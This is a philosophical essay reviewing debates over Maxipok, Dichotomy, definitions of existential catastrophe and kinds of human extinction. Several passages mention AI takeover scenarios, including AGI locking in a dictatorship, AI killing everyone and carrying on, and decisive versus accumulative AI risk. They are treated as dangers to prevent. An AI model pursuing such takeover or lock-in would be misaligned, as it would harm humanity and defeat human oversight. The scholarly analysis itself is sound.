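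Getting from there to Dichotomy is harder. The ceiling has to be low enough for most futures to get near it, but high enough that we are not near it already, since otherwise there would be little to gain from surviving. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that on a bounded view, the value of what we do today depends on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. This seems absurd, and it also weakens the case for two clusters. If the rest of the universe is already full of happy beings, humanity adds only a little to the total, and over such a small range any smooth curve relating wellbeing to value is nearly straight. A human future twice as large would then make about twice the difference.

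Their most serious objection concerns bad futures. Suppose a solar system is full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology would either make that hell ten times larger or end civilisation painlessly. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the painless end is above 90 percent. (The paper reverses the probabilities and says to use it if that chance is below 10 percent.) This reasoning suggests that badness has no lower limit, because enlarging a hell could always make it worse.

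If there is a low limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad, terrible futures could vary enormously in how bad they are, and making one of them slightly less bad might matter more than anything else. Survival could even have negative expected value, in which case maxipok would recommend the opposite of the best action. The worst use of 10²² star systems would be more than 10²² times as bad as a solar-system utopia is good, so a chance of more than one in 10²² of that outcome would outweigh the utopia.

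One reply to the paper argued that huge numbers of people are unlikely to go on living lives not worth living if they can end them, unless somebody creates suffering as a threat. This lowers the probability of hell, but surely not to one in 10²². A defender would do better to set a lower limit on badness as well, far below the upper limit on goodness, and accept that beyond some point a larger hell is hardly any worse. MacAskill and Assadi think that very implausible. But MacAskill also said in the symposium that he had no positive view he was excited about, and that the rival views had serious problems too. A bounded view is still worth considering, but it isn't a secure basis for Dichotomy.

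### If the best is vastly better than the rest

The third defence is that anything less than the best future is nearly worthless, rather than that near-best futures are easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. A civilisation would achieve enormous value by filling the universe with valorium and, by comparison, close to none by doing almost anything else.

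They call the underlying claim Extremity of the Best. It holds if the average positive use of resources, excluding uses near the very top, produces less than a thousandth as much value as the average use within 10 percent of the most efficient one. Both averages cover only what future people are likely to do. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't show that people will choose worthless ones, just as General Motors makes cars even though nearly all possible arrangements of steel and rubber are worthless.

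The evidence comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so the pattern in these reports would have to continue far beyond ordinary life to support the claim.

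Other evidence suggests a narrower range. For light, sound and weight, the strength of a sensation tends to grow with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that the same is true of pleasant feelings. But this could hold only within each kind of experience, not between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either could be vastly better than eating ice cream.

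People's choices support the same conclusion as the sensory evidence. Suppose you could choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten neutral years. Anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as the best they have had should gamble. MacAskill and Assadi think the guarantee is better, or at least not clearly worse. But they admit that human intuition is a poor guide here. An animal can lose its life in minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time, so natural selection favored a capacity for agony over one for bliss, and differently designed minds might enjoy far more. They end up agnostic about the claim.

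If the claim were true, it would also change what Maxipok means. A peaceful and prosperous world that never produced valorium would belong in the nearly worthless cluster, along with extinction. Civilisations that survived would then normally suffer an existential catastrophe, and the main way to avoid it would be to influence what future people value, which is very close to what critics of Maxipok want people to do.

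### Dividing the universe

MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if convergence is strong or valorium is supreme, future groups could divide resources among themselves, with each pursuing its own idea of the good. If 30 percent of star systems belong to groups that produce valorium and the rest are a thousandth as efficient, the future achieves just over 30 percent of the possible value. Other shares would give values anywhere from near zero to 100 percent. A single person could also divide a fortune between selfish and moral aims. They add that people today could affect the shares by slightly increasing the influence of better moral views before anyone settles space. They don't think this counts as reducing existential risk, because the change isn't drastic.

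A reader objected that a very fine division might support Dichotomy instead. With 10,000 independent groups that each have a 30 percent chance of pursuing the best aim, the share that does so will almost certainly fall between 28 and 32 percent. All the futures in which humanity reaches that stage would be worth about the same, so surviving until then would matter most.

The arithmetic is correct, but the groups would not be independent. They would all descend from one planet, and a bad idea that was popular at the time of settlement could spread to most of them. Dichotomy must also hold whatever we do. If better education raised each group's chance from 30 to 33 percent, the whole cluster would move and the future would be about a tenth better. Dividing the future among many groups makes the outcome more predictable for any given starting point, which could make influencing the starting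 point more attractive.

If value has a low ceiling, dividing the universe among groups is a weaker objection to Dichotomy. A small share of the universe might be enough to get near the ceiling, provided the other groups don't create anything bad.

### Uncertainty about Dichotomy itself

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how far the best things surpass the rest. Accounting for this uncertainty by averaging a dichotomous distribution with a non-dichotomous one gives a non-dichotomous distribution. For example, suppose someone is 60 percent confident that the future will be worth either less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the maximum. They give the other 40 percent to a view on which every value between zero and the maximum is equally likely. They should then assign a 32 percent chance to a future worth between 10 and 90 percent of the maximum.

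MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that this reasoning is too quick. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, it could dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. For example, if the best future is worth 1,000 on the dichotomous view and 1 on the other, a 10 percent credence in the first contributes 100 to the expected value, while a 90 percent credence in the second contributes 0.9.

To compare theories in this way, we need a common unit, and there is no agreement on how to choose one. One method gives the best possible future the same value on every theory. Another gives the same value to a familiar harm, such as a stubbed toe. With the second method, valorium is worth much more if Extremity of the Best is true, and that possibility has a large effect on the comparison.

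MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument proves too much, because somebody who takes seriously a theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better than ordinary ones should also take seriously theories on which they are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. If the stakes grow faster than our credence shrinks, more extreme theories always outweigh less extreme ones, and the expected value has no finite limit. The expected prize is also infinite in the St Petersburg game, where the prize doubles with every coin toss until the coin lands heads, yet nobody would pay much to play.

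This is a reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show which method is right. The simple averaging argument is more secure when used only to conclude that we should take intermediate futures seriously. It doesn't settle whether anyone can steer between them.

### Can anything short of catastrophe last?

MacAskill and Assadi note that what they call persistence scepticism, the view that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, can't replace Dichotomy as an argument for Maxipok. On this view, wars, dictatorships and changes in values might matter a great deal for centuries and then fade away. But if extinction is the only thing that lasts, people should maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives, whatever it is like, even if it consists of AIs that wiped out humanity. There would then be no reason to work on keeping AI aligned with human interests,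 which Ord ranks as the highest priority.

In 2013, a critic put a version of this objection to Beckstead, arguing that people in the far future could repair any flaw they inherited, and that a flaw they could never repair would be an existential catastrophe by definition. Beckstead replied that only drastic losses meet Bostrom's definition, and gave tentative examples of smaller permanent losses. Early wealth might determine who gets the resources of space, permanently leaving less for people who would use them well. A constitution might unfairly favour one class and never be reformed because the required majority never forms. A society might keep an inferior technical standard because switching costs more than it is worth, as the United States has kept imperial units.

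MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways such things could become nearly permanent. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind. Laws have always depended on people, who die and change their minds, but an AGI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. The second is space settlement. Star systems are so far apart that a defender might hold one against a much stronger attacker, for instance by surrounding it with clouds of dust. If so, the first groups to claim territory could keep it indefinitely, along with their values and systems of government.

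Temporary power could lead to either of these. A dictator who takes control for 10 years might use the time to secure another 20, and if AGI arrived in that period, he could make the regime permanent. Ordinary political events could therefore have permanent effects, though this would take several uncertain steps.

The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen was more doubtful at Tremlett's symposium. He argued that extinction is clearly permanent, whereas improvements to values and institutions may fade unless some lock-in event preserves them. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

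We can learn little from this comparison because the participants disagreed so widely about the chance of extinction, which here meant the end of all intelligent life descended from Earth, including AI. One put the chance this century at much less than 1 percent, and another at about 90 percent unless the world stops developing superintelligent AI. MacAskill's tentative figure for passing the point of no return was 1 to 5 percent, so lock-in could be more likely than extinction and still be improbable.

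One reader of the paper also questioned how firmly AGI could lock anything in, arguing that a system with fixed goals would still gather new evidence, which could change the meaning of the concepts its goals are built from. An AI told to protect freedom might have a very different idea of freedom after a million years. Comparing itself with a backup would reveal the change, but the AI would also need a motive to reverse it.

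### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Lock-in supports the critics only if it can produce futures of middling value. Owen Cotton-Barratt, first author of the 2016 report on global catastrophic risks, suspects that it usually wouldn't. In his Effective Altruism Forum replies to MacAskill and Assadi, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he says he thinks their Dichotomy is implausible but finds a weaker claim appealing. He suggests that most possible lock-ins that would predictably take us away from the best outcomes would make the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore already count as existential catastrophes. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but the weaker claim could still be true often enough to guide many decisions.

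Cotton-Barratt mainly objects to what MacAskill and Assadi set out to refute. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, which isn't the kind of thing that can be true or false. It should be judged by how often its advice is good compared with that of other rules the same people might adopt. Cotton-Barratt uses "strong maxipok" for the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. This claim can be false, and he has argued against it himself, saying that other rules may work better even if Dichotomy is roughly right.

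The restated Maxipok fails if some important decision has a near-best option that does little to reduce existential risk. Before giving up the rule of thumb, Cotton-Barratt would want practical guidance on finding better options, and evidence that looking for them would do more good than following Maxipok. Forethought's summary of the paper does list priorities, such as requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, delaying claims to resources in space and preventing a single country or company from controlling AGI. Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi don't show that pursuing these would do more good than following the rule. I find this persuasive, but it concerns the rule's usefulness and doesn't weaken their case against Dichotomy.

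Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another reader observed that the United States, China and Russia could all promise not to end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. At Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, took the admittedly cynical view that trajectory changes are "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". His worry applies much less to proposals that delay lock-in or spread power more widely, since people with opposed values could support those for their own protection.

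MacAskill answers that unpopular work can be worth more at the margin. Citizens already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, and he expects governments to spend more as the dangers become clearer, but hardly anyone is working to ensure that resources outside the solar system are used well. He also recalls that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical after years of research. That example is a reason to explore a neglected field, but it's weak evidence that this one will become practical too, because fields that stayed hopeless are easier to forget.

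MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges" rather than focus exclusively on existential risk. Grand challenges are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. The world government case meets this threshold, with a change of about 4 percent, and so does any decision that changes existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. Forethought stresses in its summary that reducing existential risk keeps its full absolute value under this proposal.

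Unlike Maxipok, the new category lets people compare a small risk of extinction with a slightly worse constitution for the world. But they have to estimate how much better or worse the whole future would be under each constitution, and a mistake of one part in a thousand is enough to put an issue in the wrong category. Bostrom hoped that the division of futures into two clusters would make this more complicated calculation unnecessary.

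## How much must be lost before a catastrophe counts as existential?

If possible futures fell into two clusters, a definition of existential catastrophe would not need to specify how much must be lost. Nearly every lasting loss would be either almost total or too small to matter, so any threshold between the two would classify events the same way. The definition does need to specify an amount if many futures lie in between. Bostrom requires a "drastic" loss of potential and Ord requires the loss of the greater part of it, but neither gives a figure.

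Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, roughly counts any event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Counting only extinction would be simpler but would leave out cases that matter just as much. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. The takeover does most of the damage, even though the eruption causes the extinction, so a good definition should count the takeover as an existential catastrophe.

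The benchmark suits only people who think extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves assumes for simplicity that it would be, and says that people who disagree will need a different benchmark. For instance, people who think extinction would be no great loss because of the harm humans do to animals could measure catastrophes by the value of human lives alone.

### Losing actual value

On the simplest definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves defines that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This excludes value that doesn't depend on us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. It also avoids the need to decide which future has zero value, because the definition only compares differences in value.

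The drawback of defining existential catastrophes by the value they actually destroy is that nobody can be sure at the time whether one has happened. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI and looks permanent. If it has a 5 percent chance of falling within a decade, there is about a 5 percent chance that the takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe. People could still try to reduce existential risk, since making the takeover less likely makes an enormous loss less likely, but they couldn't rank disasters by the value actually destroyed until the end of history.

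Greaves tests the definition on a case in which somebody helps a stranger cross the road. This slightly changes when the stranger gets home and whom they meet on the way, and eventually which children people conceive. A century later, one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger has brought about the loss of most of humanity's future, so under the definition it was an existential catastrophe.

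Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong. The result doesn't mean we should spend money on stopping people from helping strangers, because refusing to help was just as likely to lead to a dictator. One way to avoid the result is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. People count the deaths as part of the Boxing Day tsunami, but nobody would count a future dictatorship as part of crossing a road. But this rule would also disqualify extinction, since most of the loss from extinction is the long future that would have followed. A more promising approach is to require the loss to follow predictably from the event. If predictability matters, though, it's more natural to measure how much value people could expect to lose.

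### Losing expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed this several years earlier. On their definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of expected value. Their argument relies on a second regime that takes power and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. It is unclear whether this takeover meets Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss. Excluding it would leave out the sort of disaster people want to prevent, but if it counts and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent.

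Expected value gives a slight chance a slight weight. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth no more than extinction, which counts as 0, and the chance of escape is 1 percent. The takeover then lowers the expected value of the future from 100 to 1. If the regime later makes escape impossible, it falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the expected value that remained. The first catastrophe destroyed 99 times as much, but both belong to the same category. If humanity escapes instead, they call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

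Greaves specifies that the fraction is of the expected value of humanity's future, so that happy aliens elsewhere don't make our losses look smaller. She then states the condition as an inequality. Write EV for the expected value as things stand, EV(C) for the expected value given event C, and EV(X) for the expected value given immediate, painless extinction. C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

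The threshold for an existential catastrophe is a loss equal to some fraction, α, of what would be lost in extinction. Greaves says one might set α at 90 percent, but that 50 percent would also be reasonable. She calls the choice "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and thinks this is appropriate, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

Some catastrophes fall between those figures, and one of her examples is climate change so extreme that it permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come any sooner. Suppose the Earth can support only 40 percent as many people at every future time, with no change in how well off each person is. If value is proportional to the number of people and nobody ever leaves the Earth, the loss is 60 percent of the loss from extinction. This counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent,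 but not if α is 90 percent.

A war could cause the same expected loss by leaving a 60 percent chance of a permanent collapse as bad as extinction and a 40 percent chance of complete recovery. Under the inequality, the war and the climate catastrophe count the same, although the climate catastrophe leaves humanity with a diminished future and the war leads to either collapse or full recovery. Ord's wording doesn't settle either case. The greater part of the potential has gone, as he requires, but he also requires that very little remain, and 40 percent is more than that.

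The choice of α can greatly change estimates of existential risk. Suppose this century has a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the climate catastrophe, and that the two can't both happen. The existential risk is then 2 percent if α is 90 percent, and 12 percent if α is 50 percent. Two researchers who agree on every fact and value could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of six because they chose different values of α.

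They would still agree that the expected loss is 8 percent of the value of the future (0.02 × 100 + 0.10 × 60). Stefánsson makes the general point in *Catastrophic Risk* that people who maximise expected utility care only about how bad an outcome is and how likely it is, not whether it falls below some threshold.

The inequality also gives the wrong results if extinction would be an improvement. Suppose the future is worth −100 because it contains so much suffering, and extinction is worth 0. With α at 50 percent, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if the loss it causes is greater than −50. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0 and therefore counts, while extinction causes a loss of −100 and doesn't. Greaves never meant the inequality for such cases, but they show that its results depend heavily on her assumption that extinction is bad.

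### Bad news and bad events

The term EV(C) is ambiguous because there are two ways to calculate the expected value "given" an event. Conditioning treats the event as something we have learned. It discards every possibility in which the event doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Counterfactual imaging estimates what difference the event would make. It moves probability from possibilities without the event to possibilities with it, but leaves unchanged whatever the event wouldn't affect.

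A cancer test illustrates the difference between conditioning and imaging. Conditioning on a positive result lowers our estimate of a patient's life expectancy, because people who test positive are more likely to have cancer. Imaging on that result leaves the estimate unchanged, because the test doesn't cause cancer.

In Greaves's main example, which she calls Secret Lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. Its opponents organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win, but advanced AI has made the regime permanent. Only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Suppose the public later finds out. Is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

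Suppose people had thought the regime had a 20 percent chance of being permanent. A future in which it falls is worth 100 and one in which it lasts is worth 0, so the expected value before the discovery is 80. Suppose people had a 50 percent chance of finding convincing evidence of permanence if the regime was permanent, and a 1 percent chance if it wasn't.

- **Conditioning:** Finding the evidence raises the probability that the regime is permanent to 0.1/0.108, or about 93 percent. The expected value falls from 80 to about 7, a loss of 91 percent, so the discovery is an existential catastrophe even if α is 90 percent.
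- **Imaging:** The discovery doesn't make the regime any more permanent than it was. The probability of permanence stays at 20 percent and the expected value at 80, so the discovery costs nothing.

Imaging seems to give the right answer, that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over and the public only learned of it later. Greaves mildly prefers it for this reason. Calling the discovery a catastrophe, as conditioning does, wouldn't necessarily lead people to waste resources preventing it, since they can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. But conditioning would be a poor choice for a severity scale, because it would score astronomers' announcement of an unstoppable asteroid nearly as high as the impact.

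### Whose evidence?

Even with imaging, whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on who is judging. Just before the takeover, members of the inner circle, who built the technology, are 99 percent sure that the regime would be permanent, while everybody else gives this a 20 percent chance. If a temporary regime would do little harm in the long run, the takeover would eliminate 99 percent of the expected value on the insiders' evidence, but only 20 percent on everyone else's. So whether α is 50 or 90 percent, the insiders should call it an existential catastrophe and the public should not.

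Greaves accepts that the concept is relative to evidence in this way, and suggests that the evidence might be the speaker's or perhaps that of humanity as a whole. The verdict in this example also depends on how people describe the event. If they ask about "a takeover by a permanent dictatorship", the description already includes the permanence, so nearly everything would be lost on anyone's evidence. If they ask only about "a takeover", ordinary people reach the milder verdict.

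Relying on current evidence also makes it hard to judge past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known this since. Someone who asked in 2023 whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe would find that it made no difference to the expected value, because their probabilities already took it into account. The natural solution is to use the evidence people had before the takeover. Greaves adds that Bayesian accounts of science face a similar puzzle about old evidence, so a solution to that puzzle should work here too.

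Another option, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind, is to replace evidence with objective chances. These would have to be the kind of chance we mean when we say a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. President Kennedy seems to have meant something similar when he put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between a third and a half. The chances of fundamental physics wouldn't work, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future had a probability of 1 all along.

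Secret Lock-in isn't a problem if we use objective chances, because the takeover lowers the chance of a good future whether or not anyone knows about it, and the discovery doesn't lower it further. But the chance of a war may depend on whether we describe the world in terms of psychology, biology or political science, and it isn't obvious which description should count. Greaves leans towards using evidence instead because of this complication, though she thinks readers could reasonably disagree.

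### Losing potential

Greaves argues that "potential" in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, properly interpreted, means expected value. Her test case is a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown.

Suppose humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. The dictatorship then destroys hardly any of it, because people might still overthrow the regime and reach that future. Almost nothing could destroy potential in this sense. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. One could count only realistic futures, but deciding which ones are realistic requires probabilities. It then makes more sense to weight each future by its probability than to count it fully or not at all.

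Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This definition would exclude many of the catastrophes people worry about, which are catastrophes because people won't act well. A dictatorship, for example, would not count, because it would end immediately if everyone, including the dictator, did the best thing possible.

If the regime is no better than extinction, the takeover loses 99 percent as much ordinary expected value as extinction would, so it is clearly an existential catastrophe. It still counts as one if humanity later gets lucky and escapes, whereas a definition based on actual value would imply that no existential catastrophe had occurred. The expected-value definition is more useful for deciding what to prevent, because people have to decide before they know the outcome.

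Greaves's preferred definition adds to the inequality the condition that the loss must be permanent. She explains why with a deliberately unrealistic case. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates more people than anyone expects to live after 2200 and tortures them all their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, this reduces expected value as much as extinction would, but the condition excludes it because the future after 2200 is as good as before.

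She defends this condition on practical grounds, saying that it focuses attention on realistic dangers, none of which resemble the sadist's century. The condition is harder to justify as a claim about how bad outcomes are. A severity scale based on total value would rank the sadist's century as at least as bad as extinction, but the existential threshold groups it with disasters that are vastly less bad.

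### Several smaller losses

All these definitions apply to one event at a time, so they can miss a series of smaller losses. For example, four successive disasters could each permanently destroy 20 percent of the remaining value.

| Disaster | Value before | Value lost | Value left | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Second | 80 | 16 | 64 | 36% |
| Third | 64 | 12.8 | 51.2 | 48.8% |
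| Fourth | 51.2 | 10.2 | 41 | 59% |

None of these alone comes close to being an existential catastrophe, even with α at 50 percent, but together they destroy 59 percent of the future's value, about as much as the climate catastrophe above. With α at 90 percent, it would take eleven such disasters to reach the threshold. Sixty-nine successive losses of only 1 percent would also destroy just over half of the future's value.

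Suppose four disasters each destroy 20 percent of the value that remains. The fourth takes the total loss past 50 percent, but it destroys the least value of the four. If people could prevent only one, it wouldn't matter which, because any three would leave 51.2 percent of the original value. So it would be a mistake to prioritize the fourth just because it crosses the threshold.

Another solution is to treat all four as a single event. Stefánsson discusses a similar problem using the example of a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people. The regional governor called it a catastrophe, but people would be much less likely to use that word for 155 deaths in a hundred road accidents over four months. The philosopher Martin Peterson defines a catastrophe as any outcome whose value falls below some threshold. Whether the road deaths qualify depends on whether we count them as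 one outcome, which would be natural if they all resulted from a decision to raise the speed limit and less natural if they were unrelated. Likewise, four losses caused by the same government's policy might count as one existential catastrophe, while four unrelated losses of the same size would not, even though they would diminish the future equally.

The version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances avoids this problem, because no one has to decide where one event ends and the next begins. Under this version, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if expected value falls by a large enough fraction between them. With α at 50 percent, a period contains an existential catastrophe if it covers all four disasters, but not if it covers only three. However, somebody has to choose the dates, and a slow enough decline won't count as existential over any single decade but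 will over a thousand years.

Ord would presumably not count the four disasters at all. In a passage quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), he says he understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out an important way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, lesser harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and unemployment gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

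In this scenario the harms also interact, so the final collapse could be much larger than the shock that sets it off. Expected value can reflect this, because each earlier harm makes collapse more likely and so lowers the expected value of the future before anything collapses. Kasirzadeh mentions critical thresholds that the accumulated harms might cross but does not say where they lie.

### Does it matter that the line is blurred?

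Many useful terms have no exact boundary. A five-year-old is a child and a forty-year-old is an adult, although nobody can name the day on which childhood ends. Similarly, extinction next year would clearly be an existential catastrophe and a recession in one country clearly wouldn't be, whether α is 50 or 90 percent.

A precise boundary may mark no important difference. We could divide people at a height of 170 centimetres and agree on who belonged to each group, but somebody of 171 centimetres would still be closer in height to somebody of 169 than to a basketball player. Similarly, if we set the threshold α at exactly 50 percent, we would know how to classify a loss of 51 percent, but that loss wouldn't be much worse than one of 49 percent.

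Stefánsson describes two definitions of catastrophe. Under Peterson's, an outcome exactly at the threshold would not be catastrophic if it were even slightly better. The legal scholar Richard Posner instead requires a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. Greaves's inequality resembles Peterson's definition because it sets a threshold on a continuous range. People who treat existential catastrophes as a separate class often seem to have something like Posner's definition in mind, with a real gap between these disasters and all others, but the inequality doesn't show that such a gap exists.

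Let α be the percentage loss at which a catastrophe counts as existential. If no disasters would cause losses between 50 and 90 percent, it makes no difference which of those figures we choose for α. The choice matters more the more disasters fall in that range, so the argument about α largely depends on whether Dichotomy is true.

Choosing the lower figure wouldn't answer *Endgame Philosophy*'s complaint about genocide, because even a genocide that killed millions would usually destroy far less than half of humanity's expected future. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's methods, objects more generally that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions. Stating α would remove one source of ambiguity, but the inequality would still depend on somebody's view of what makes a future valuable.

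A vague threshold does more harm when a decision depends entirely on which side of it an event falls. Suppose one programme would remove a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy 51 percent of humanity's future. Another, at the same price, would remove a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy 49 percent. The first saves an expected 5.1 percent of the future and the second saves 9.8 percent. With α at 50 percent, however, only the first reduces existential risk, so someone following Maxipok would choose it unless the lesser disaster would make an existential one more likely. They would need to estimate both losses to calculate either side of the inequality, but would then use those estimates only to check which loss is above 50 percent.

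## When is humanity extinct, and when has it survived?

Drawing the line at extinction still requires deciding who counts as human, how early an extinction must come to matter, and how to classify a population that is alive but can't last. It seems to avoid the arguments about α because anyone can tell whether people are alive without estimating what the future is worth.

### Who counts as humanity

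The simplest definition in Greaves' survey equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. One of her objections is that *Homo sapiens* could go extinct by evolving into another species, which need not be bad. She says the same about replacement by genetically enhanced people, by AI, or even by a competitor species that evolved without our help, as long as the replacements are intelligent and sentient.

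Where people live doesn't matter to Greaves either. If the Earth became uninhabitable but people lived equally well on other planets, humanity would have survived, though the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation wouldn't count. If existential catastrophe is to be defined in terms of extinction at all, she thinks the best wording is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

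Bostrom's phrase, "Earth-originating intelligent life", doesn't require sentience, so a civilisation of machines that felt nothing would fit his wording but not hers. Yet she adds that a takeover by such machines need not be a catastrophe if they later created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six kinds of human extinction and defines three. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction means that it dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that it leaves successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The table applies these definitions to five cases, assuming that consciousness is what successors ought to have.

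| Case | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enhanced humans replace *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | No |
| A conscious AI kills everyone and carries on | Yes | No | No |
| An AI without consciousness does the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only a settlement on Mars survives | No | No | No |

Even Torres does not use the terms consistently. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, which discusses a survey of philosophers, Torres uses "terminal extinction" only for cases with no successors, which the later article calls "final extinction". The Daily Nous piece calls the change of *Homo sapiens* into a posthuman species "phyletic extinction".

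The conscious AI is the awkward case in the table because it gets the same three answers as the enhanced humans in the row above, even though only the AI case involves murder. Torres (2025) says in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that, on the broad definitions of humanity, the AI's attack would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone. Two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction even if one wants to preserve our species and the other hopes to replace it. Torres calls the second position "pro-extinctionist".

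That label suits some people, such as the philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes. Shiller offered a speculative argument for engineering our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could have the planet's resources. The label suits Greaves much less well, since she claims only that replacement need not be an existential catastrophe. A takeover that killed 8.2 billion people would still be the deadliest event in history, but a record of only whether humanity survived would leave out those deaths. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, also used successors to support the other side, imagining people evolving into a better species as a reason not to equate existential risk with human extinction.

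Digital minds make extinction even harder to define. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes extinction its main concern partly because people should find it easier to agree on what extinction is than on what benefits humanity. But it leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if emulations (simulations of human minds) were still running after all biological humans were gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction biologically and says that anyone who wants to count successors as human survival must first define what continuity they need to have with us.

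Definitions of survival differ widely in how much continuity with us they require. An emulation might have a lot, such as the memories of a particular person. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Torres quotes, count only "descendants" of at least comparable moral status, though these may be non-biological. If octopuses evolved and built a civilisation after we had gone, that would count as survival under Greaves's wording about life from Earth, but not under her wording with MacAskill, because octopuses are not our descendants.

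These differences hardly matter for a nuclear war or a pandemic in this century, because no successor is ready to replace humanity, but they matter a great deal for AI and genetic engineering.

### How early is too early

Greaves specifies *premature* extinction for much the same reason as Bostrom, that humanity is bound to die out eventually whatever anyone does.

Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, but physical limits set a later deadline. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, but that people may have adapted or moved away by then.

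The astronomer Carl Sagan used a much shorter period in 1983. He estimated that another 10 million years of humanity would mean 500 trillion more people, and *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) repeats his figure. If 10 million years were the longest we could last, extinction next year would lose all 500 trillion. Extinction after 5 million years would lose half of them, and after 9.9 million years it would lose 1 percent. All three extinctions would be premature, but nobody would call the third a disaster on the scale of the first. Prematurity comes in degrees, so adding "premature" to a definition still leaves open how much must be lost.

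### Alive but doomed

In the IEET essay on types of risk, Torres argues that a species is either extinct or not, whereas survivability is a matter of degree. The claim about extinction is right at any given moment, once we have decided who is human. But Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, a process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The process could take centuries, and its outcome could be settled near the beginning.

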